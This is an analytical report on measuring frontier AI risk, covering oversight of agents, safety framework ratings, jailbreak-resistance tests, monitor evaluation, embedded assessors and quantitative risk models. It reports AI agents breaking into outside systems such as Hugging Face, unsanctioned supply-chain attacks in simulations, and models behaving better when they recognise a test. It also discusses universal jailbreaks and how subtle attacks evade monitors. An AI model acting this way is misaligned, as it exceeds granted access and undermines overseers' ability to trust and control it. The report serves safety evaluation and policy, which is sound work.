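The expected harm from agents' unauthorised actions is N × q × d, where N is the number of hours that agents work, q is the rate of harmful unauthorised actions per hour, and d is the average damage from each one before somebody stops it. As an invented example, suppose that N grows fourfold and q falls to a tenth. If people check less often and d rises eightfold, expected harm rises by a factor of 4 × 0.1 × 8 = 3.2. If better monitoring keeps d constant, expected harm falls by 60 per cent. The agents are equally capable and equally well behaved in both cases, which differ only in oversight.

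Greater reliability may not reduce q, because success rates measure whether an agent finishes its task, while q depends on what it would do to finish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing their assigned goal with great persistence. Reliability also makes a model more useful to a criminal who controls it. Researchers can measure restraint directly, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

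The strongest argument against treating the time horizon as a measure of risk is that people can choose how much authority to give agents. A company could let agents work on week-long projects and still require approval before they spend money, change their own monitoring or connect to a new system. But approvals take time, and companies adopt agents largely to save time. Reviewers will also find fewer problems as agents become more reliable, which makes the reviews easier to cut.

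Longer horizons therefore raise the risk of losing control unless oversight improves enough to compensate, and the horizon doesn't measure oversight. Sarma and colleagues suggest another trigger for reassessment, which is when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Regulators could pair that trigger with a limit on unchecked authority. For instance, before giving agents projects twice as long, a company would have to show that it could still detect and stop a harmful action as quickly as before.

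## Tests and ratings of safeguards

A company can't show that its safeguards would stop a harmful action until somebody has tested them. Capability scores don't provide this evidence. When two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest simulated network in December, testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

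Suppose two companies release models that get the same score on a capability test, and criminals try to misuse each one 1,000 times. If the first company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts and the second's stop 70 per cent, 10 attempts succeed against the first model and 300 against the second.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The effort the developer had put into its defences mattered most.

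A published policy or a new safety team shows that a company has made plans, and perhaps that a safeguard exists, but only testing or real use can show that the safeguard works.

### What companies promise

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

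| Part of the framework | Example of what it should contain | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A way to find risks that nobody has listed yet | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The largest risk the company will accept | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | A senior risk officer and internal audits | 20% | 75% |

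The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Many used the words "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A stronger framework would state what test result a safeguard must achieve (a key control indicator) once a model reaches a given level of capability, and commit the company to pausing development if the safeguard fell short.

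The law may discourage precise commitments. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer vague commitments because they are harder to violate.

The study scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and companies may do more or less than they write down. A low score therefore does not prove that a company's safeguards are weak. The scores are more useful for tracking changes. If a company deletes a promise to pause, outsiders learn something about its intentions before any accident. But they also need to know the company's reasons, because some revisions correct a rule that didn't work.

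The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

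The index combines ratings of documents with some test results, such as models' scores on safety benchmarks. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The overall grade is the average of the six areas, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more about its models without making any of them harder to misuse.

Missing information also makes the ratings harder to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition where it stopped answering the survey. Its practices may have got worse, but the reviewers also had less information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims. It also can't assess how well they protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this. The omission is serious because a thief who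 copied those files could run the model without the company's safeguards.

The ratings still have some use, because a company with no plan for a dangerous model will probably respond badly to one. But a high rating doesn't guarantee a good response. The Global Health Security Index also scored plans and institutions, and its top-ranked country did badly in the pandemic that followed.

### Deadlines for hiring auditors

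In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out a voluntary safety accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The right-hand column below suggests evidence that would show each commitment had improved safety.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence of an effect |
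|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Faults the team found and the company fixed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Published findings, including failed safeguards |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Controls that work by the promised date |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Share of test attacks that the controls stop |
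| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee review | Decisions that changed because of it |

All five commitments are activity measures. A company could meet every deadline while its models became easier to misuse, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls could still matter a great deal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in such ways at Hugging Face. The auditors' findings on whether the controls work will be more informative than the date on which a company hired the auditors.

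### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

AISI tests safeguards by having experts try to get past them. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that makes a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

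A pass rate of zero can't show whether safeguards are improving, so AISI also measures how much effort each attack takes. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, about a 40-fold increase. The improvement doesn't extend to all harmful content. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards against hacking have since become a priority too, and in 2026 AISI's team needed about six hours to defeat those on the newest version of ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026).

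How much protection seven hours provides depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose attackers give up at a constant rate, after an average time m. The share still trying after time T is then

Share remaining = e^(−T/m)

| Average time before giving up | Still trying after 10 minutes | Still trying after 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 72% | About one in a million |
| 2 hours | 92% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 99.6% | 84% |

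On these invented figures, the stronger safeguard stops nearly all casual attackers but few determined ones. Most novices would need longer than AISI's experts to find a jailbreak, but one successful attacker can share it with thousands of others, who then don't have to find their own. The time a company takes to discover and fix a jailbreak therefore matters as much as the time an attacker takes to find one.

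Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of the effort needed to break safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the cost of running it is a better measure.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tested four models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The table shows the results beside each company's grade in the *AI Safety Index*.

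| Company | Overall grade | Model tested | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The two measures put the companies in the same order, but with only four companies this would happen by chance about one time in 12. The grades also don't show how large the differences between companies are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, yet OpenAI's model was at least 46 times as expensive to defeat.

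The $14,000 figure does not guarantee safety, and that is a small sum for a government or a criminal gang. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and found that expertise could multiply successful attacks on some models tenfold. AISI's experts have defeated every system they reported on, so one automated search that finds no jailbreak is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

### Testing the monitors

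Resistance to jailbreaks mainly guards against people who misuse a model. When an agent misbehaves by itself, the important safeguard is often the system that monitors it. The need for good monitors may be growing. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

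A monitor's score depends on which kinds of misbehaviour testers include. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of obvious attacks and 50 per cent of subtle ones. If nine in ten test attacks are obvious, the monitor scores 94 per cent. An agent that made only subtle attacks would get past it half the time.

In November, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study in which the choice of attack strategy could make tests of monitors misleading and undermine claims that the monitors were reliable. A company that reports a catch rate should therefore also report how its testers chose the attacks, and the rate for the type of attack the monitor caught least often. A good test could also supply the figure missing for Anthropic's monitor, the share of harmful actions it lets through.

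### The weakest model within reach

Even a perfect score for one company would reveal little about the total risk, because an attacker can go elsewhere. If several models are good enough for an attack, the attacker needs to defeat only the cheapest:

Effort needed = the lowest effort among all available models that can do the job

In FAR.AI's test, raising the cost for Claude from $14,000 to $1 million would not have stopped an attacker who could get adequate help from Grok for $58. But if an attack needed abilities that only Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol had, the attacker would have to get past their strong safeguards. A measure of safeguards across the industry therefore has to account for capability, and the result will differ between a simple fraud and a biological weapon.

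Open-weight models limit what safeguards can achieve. Davies reports that their safeguards were 15 times easier to defeat than those of closed models. But users who have the model's files don't have to get around its safeguards, because they can remove its tendency to refuse with little effort and switch off any separate monitor.

In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and its later comparison of hacking abilities found a gap of four to seven months. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, people could probably download a model with similar ability between May and September. Even perfect safeguards on the closed model would only delay misuse until then.

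That delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", is still valuable. Whether it is long enough depends on the hazard. A company may patch a program in a week, but a country needs longer to stockpile vaccines.

Developers may be able to protect open models more permanently by leaving certain harmful material out of training, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. AISI describes early evidence for this method, but it is unclear how well it works in practice. Users can't switch such a safeguard off. Evaluators would need a different test to measure how much effort it takes to teach the model the missing skill.

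### Assessors inside the companies

Most outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't check by seeing only the finished model, such as whether monitors cover every agent and what staff do after an alert.

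In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began to let outside assessors work inside the company. The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Known staff and duration | Six people | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a team from Transluce for six weeks |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require some redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
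| Right to describe limits | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic has the right to redact sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors.

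OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of partners and the work they plan to do.

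Embedded evaluations could produce more useful indicators than any rating of documents. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether models undermine it while OpenAI's staff are using them. Answering the first could give an early warning, and answering the second would uncover failures in use.

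Evaluators who have access may still lack independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but they can also have social ties to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

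The last objection is the hardest to answer, and it also applies to OpenAI's assessors. A bank examiner has legal powers, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could decline to invite them back. An assessor that hopes to return has a reason to soften its criticism. Redaction is also a problem even when the assessor is open about it, as METR was about the evidence missing from its October assessment of Anthropic.

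METR seems better placed at Anthropic than any one assessor is at OpenAI, because it can look for problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. But OpenAI uses four organisations, so its evidence depends less on one group's judgement. METR works at both companies, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

### Do stronger safeguards lead to fewer failures?

A measure of safeguards would be a proven leading indicator if better scores were followed by fewer or milder failures in use. The framework scores, the *AI Safety Index*, AISI's effort figures and FAR.AI's costs don't include a comparison with later failures. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

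Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which ranked first, second and fourth of nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, all disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems during tests. As with incident reports, these better-rated companies probably appear to fail more because they look harder for failures and disclose more of them. The index's indicators also include major incidents and companies' responses to them, so any link between its grades and incidents would be partly built in.

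To test whether safeguard scores predict failures, a study would need each model's score from before release, the amount of use afterwards, and the number and severity of confirmed failures. If a stronger safeguard halved the failure rate, researchers comparing equal amounts of use would need about 49 failures under the weaker safeguard and 24 under the stronger one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Biological misuse is too rare for such a study, but fraud and ordinary hacking may be common enough.

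Researchers would also have to estimate how many failures the company missed. One way is to plant harmless imitations of misuse in the data. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases and finds 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real cases, so it missed about 10. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Comparing companies would still be risky because they attract different users. A better test would follow one company as it strengthened its safeguards against only one kind of misuse. Suppose it strengthened its safeguards against hacking but not fraud, and confirmed hacking misuse then fell from 20 to 8 cases per million relevant requests while fraud fell from 10 to 8. Hacking misuse would have fallen to 40 per cent of its earlier level and fraud to 80 per cent, so the stronger safeguards may have roughly halved hacking misuse.

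Much of the necessary data isn't public. Gleave explains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers may be afraid to report jailbreaks, because looking for them can break a company's rules. Companies that do receive reports may dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, and they decide for themselves when to fix them. A shared record of when each jailbreak was found, how severe it was and when it was fixed would at least show how long safeguards stay broken.

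Even a convincing result from one company would not show whether attackers had switched to another model. If hackers abandoned a well-defended model for an open one, the company's figures would improve while the number of victims stayed the same. Researchers would need to compare the company's figures with national records of attacks that identify the models used.

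## Expert forecasts and risk models

A capability score, a trial with novices and a jailbreak test each measure one step on the way to a catastrophe. To judge how dangerous a model is overall, a government has to combine these measurements, usually by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Forecasters mostly do this by judgement, while risk modellers break the path into steps and estimate each one. There have been no AI catastrophes to check the estimates against, so it matters which parts of them come from data and which from opinion.

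### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. It asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the same risk assuming something else happens first.

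| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Their estimate assumes that nobody can download a frontier model, but today's best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones.

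AI reached these abilities much earlier than forecast. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

That error also affects the baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q that AI will pass the virology test in time to matter. To be consistent, the forecaster's overall estimate must satisfy

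0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk if AI does not pass)

Since the last term can't be negative, q can be at most 20 per cent. A forecaster with these numbers therefore thought that AI probably would not pass in time, and needed a new baseline once it had. (The published figures are medians across many people, so this holds only roughly.)

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters about Active Site's laboratory trial, some months after o3 had passed the test, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, not 1.5 per cent. The estimate was this low even though the definition of the outbreak was slightly broader and also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups of forecasters had different members, and several companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect. But people may also overestimate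 how much a test result will change their minds.

Estimates that assumed practical success were more consistent. In the later survey, the median risk was 1.3 per cent if half of the novices in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks, very close to the earlier study's 1.25 per cent if half of non-experts succeeded in making influenza. The similarity may be a coincidence, but people plausibly find it easier to judge the danger of novices who can do the work than the danger of a high score on a written test.

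Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. When forecasters learned that AI had not detectably helped the novices, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

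Expertise in the subject did not guarantee good forecasts. The median virologist predicted that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16 per cent. The true figure was 5.2 per cent. The groups were small, so the gap between their forecasts could be partly luck, but it is still a reason to ask both groups.

### Which events would change forecasters' minds

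Forecasters can also help choose which indicators to watch. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the near-term events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with the probability of extinction on each branch.

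The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. Their measure, the value of information, is the amount that someone expects to learn from finding out whether an event happened. If U is extinction and c is the event, then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. When a belief moves from p to q, it equals

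KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so the researchers divide the result by the most that person could learn, which is the entropy of the original belief, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The final score is the percentage of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove.

Take a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 2 per cent, and compare two invented events.

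| Event | Chance it happens | Extinction risk if it does | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious warning sign | 10% | 11% | 1% | 13% |
| A near-disaster | 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.3% |

For the warning sign, the two divergences are 0.102 and 0.0031, so the value of information is 0.1 × 0.102 + 0.9 × 0.0031 = 0.013. This is about 13 per cent of the entropy of a 2 per cent belief, which is 0.098. The near-disaster would change the forecaster's mind much more if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, so asking about it now is only a tenth as useful as asking about the warning sign.

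These were the questions the superforecasters rated highest:

| Event | Deadline | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other rights | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% |
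| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% |

Of ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, the best scored only 0.28 per cent. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. Asking experts what would change their minds therefore seems a much better way to find indicators than using popular forecasting questions.

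The top score was only 6 per cent, so even the best single question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. That question is also a lagging indicator, since many people would already have died by the time it was answered yes. The value of information doesn't account for lead time, so a government looking for early warnings would have to discard some of the highest-scoring questions. The question about disabling a power-seeking system might be more useful, since that could happen before any deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard such a question can be to settle. OpenAI's agents hacked into other systems, but people could disagree about whether they were seeking power or just looking for test answers.

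The ranking also depends on who does the rating. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned their systems. Nearly all the superforecasters were sceptical about extinction and the experts were worried about it, so the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from forecasting skill or from prior opinions. Participants made some of the forecasts in less than a minute. A high score means only that an event would change someone's mind. If that person is wrong about what the event implies, watching for it could make their forecast worse.

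### Pairing danger with safeguards

Even with a perfect forecast of the danger, a company would still have to decide what to do about it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that companies first choose a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk they will accept, and then use a risk model to translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair combines a key risk indicator, a proxy for the danger such as a score on a hacking test, with a key control indicator, a proxy for the strength of the safeguards such as the number of successful jailbreaks per month.

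In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company must protect a model's weights to a specified security standard if the model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. In the simplest case, where safeguards stop a share s of attacks and risk falls in proportion,

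Required s = 1 − (risk tolerance / risk without safeguards)

If the risk tolerance is 1 per cent a year and the model would create a risk of 5 per cent without safeguards, the safeguards must stop 80 per cent of attacks. If a better model raises the risk without safeguards to 20 per cent, they must stop 95 per cent. A company whose safeguards still stopped only 80 per cent would then face a 4 per cent risk, four times its tolerance. Under the framework, it would have to pause development until its safeguards could stop 95 per cent.

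The framework covers three areas of control: keeping a model from being stolen or escaping, preventing harm from its use, and giving positive evidence that a dangerous model is safe. According to Campos and colleagues, nobody had shown by early 2025 how to provide such evidence with high confidence for large language models. A company would therefore have needed new methods to meet a strict target in that area.

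Models can also reach the thresholds sooner than planned. Within a year of the paper's publication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving about 55 to 60 per cent of Cybench. A company that had adopted the fictional rule would have needed its stronger security almost immediately, and such measures take a long time to build. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to choose thresholds and prepare safeguards before the final training run, using trends from earlier models to predict which thresholds the new model will cross.

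### From a test score to a financial loss

The risk model that connects the thresholds is the hard part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by governments. The most fully explained model covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom.

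Murray and colleagues first estimate the annual loss without help from AI:

Annual loss = groups × attacks per group × chance of success × cost per successful attack

| Factor | Estimate (plausible range) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | Reports on ransomware gangs, followed by assumptions about how many fit the scenario |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | Mostly judgement, because failed attacks rarely become public |
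| Chance of success | 6.4% | Judgement about nine steps, informed by security reports |
| Cost per successful attack | $815,000 | Surveys of victims and reports on ransom payments, with adjustments |

Multiplying the four factors gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The cost estimate is based on the most data. It consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. Even this estimate may overstate the average cost, because the main survey asked companies about their most serious attack.

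The estimate for the number of attacks is much less well supported. The modellers calculated that a group had time for about 150 a year. They also got 350 by working backwards from known successes, and 400 by considering how often criminals would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first calculation. Choosing 400 from the same evidence would double the estimated annual loss.

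The modellers calculated the chance of a successful attack by estimating how often attackers would complete each step, given that they had completed the one before. They put getting into the network at 60 per cent, running malicious code at 50 per cent and gaining administrator rights at 70 per cent. Multiplying these by the rates for six more steps, each between 65 and 90 per cent, gives a 6.4 per cent chance of success. Because the rates multiply, modest help from AI could matter a lot. If AI raised each of the nine rates by a tenth of its value, the chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.1⁹, from 6.4 to 15 per cent. If the number of groups and the attacks per group each rose by a tenth as well, annual losses would nearly triple.

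The modellers then connect these factors to scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that an AI model has to find, exploit or fix. An expert receives a description of the hardest task that a hypothetical model can complete and estimates how each factor would change if criminals had that model. No data link a benchmark score to the number of criminal groups, so this step relies entirely on judgement. Some of the links are also tenuous. To estimate the chance that a victim pays, the modellers use Cybench partly because it contains cryptography puzzles, and they acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for measuring ransom negotiations.

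Nine human experts made these estimates for the ransomware scenario. To cover the other eight, the modellers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security specialists. They ran both methods on the ransomware scenario to compare them. The AI's estimates of probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts predicted far larger increases in total losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. These are the AI's published estimates for ransomware:

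| | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 | 250 |
| Most likely annual loss | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90% range for annual loss | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

(The $103 million comes from a simulation that includes the uncertainty in every factor, so it isn't comparable with the $102 million from simple multiplication.)

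The most likely loss roughly doubles from the left column to the right, but within the left column, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The model is therefore much more useful for showing how a loss might grow than for estimating its size. The test scores are over a year old, and AI models have since broken into hardened simulated networks on their own, so the right column is probably closer to today's abilities.

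The model also assumes that criminals can use all of the AI's capabilities without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated loss. The modellers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and a key control indicator would enter the calculation through this factor. They left it out because determined attackers could still jailbreak even the best models.

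Researchers could check this model's predictions fairly soon, unlike a forecast of extinction. The model implies about 128 successful attacks a year without AI. If attacks were independent, that number would usually vary by only about 11 by chance, so anyone able to count the attacks would easily notice a doubling. As a rough check, Murray and colleagues scaled up their estimate of ransom income to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the model's overall scale, but errors in several of its factors could still be canceling out.

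*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar model for biology, combining past cases with expert estimates. It estimates how the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack. Successful attacks of this kind are too rare for researchers to check the result the way they could check the ransomware model.

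### Limiting risk or limiting capability

A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, such as a 1 per cent annual chance of $500 million in damage. The case for using them instead of capability thresholds is that harm is what people care about. Murray and colleagues argue that a company that measures only capabilities can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger, or whether they are sufficient. Capability tests usually consider one ability at a time, but an attack may need several. A common limit on harm would also let regulators compare a hacking model with a biology model.

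Other industries already set explicit risk limits. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A public regulator chose that limit, whereas AI companies currently choose their own. They usually don't state it, but any decision to release a model implies that somebody found the remaining risk acceptable.

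Yet Campos and colleagues still call capability level the most important key risk indicator, and acknowledge that connecting capabilities to risk remains difficult. For example, suppose a regulator limited losses from the type of attack in the ransomware model to $500 million a year. The model's most likely estimate for the AI of October 2025 is about a fifth of that limit, but the top of the range is more than three times the limit, so whether the AI passed would depend on which figure the regulator used. A company that did its own modelling could also choose favourable assumptions at a dozen points, and an outsider would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

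A hacking test can be flawed too, but two evaluators can run it on the same model and compare their results. It therefore makes sense to use the risk threshold in advance, to set the capability threshold and decide how strong the safeguards must be, and then to use the test result to trigger the response. If the risk model later proves too optimistic, the regulator can lower the capability threshold without arguing again about how much harm is acceptable.

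### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

All these methods work only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Murray and colleagues say their approach can't handle entirely new kinds of attack. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper by Carpenter and colleagues, tries to address this by having one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, then give each scenario a probability and a range of losses, and decision-makers combine the results.

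An invented example shows why the writing matters as much as the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Runaway agents disable a major cloud provider | 2% | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| AI-assisted epidemic | 0.2% | $2 trillion | $4 billion |

The total is $4.9 billion a year. If the underwriters had put the chance of a grid attack at half its true value, the total would be $0.25 billion too low. If nobody had thought of the epidemic, it would be $4 billion too low, and better data on familiar dangers would not correct that error.

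Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is a sound precaution because adding details tends to make a story feel more likely, even though it can only make the story less likely. But the underwriters still have to produce a number for an event with no history, and they may have little more to go on than the forecasters did. The method is therefore more reliable for identifying additional dangers than for quantifying them.

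### Are the numbers good enough to guide policy?

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, argues in its 2026 guide for policymakers that probabilities like these are too uncertain to steer policy, and that reducing society's vulnerability matters more. The ranges above strongly support this objection. Forecasters' estimates for an epidemic differed 200-fold, and the ransomware model's range was just as wide, even though ransomware attacks happen every week. Reducing vulnerability helps despite this uncertainty, because good offline backups speed a company's recovery from ransomware whether or not AI wrote the code, and detecting outbreaks early benefits a country even if the next one is natural.

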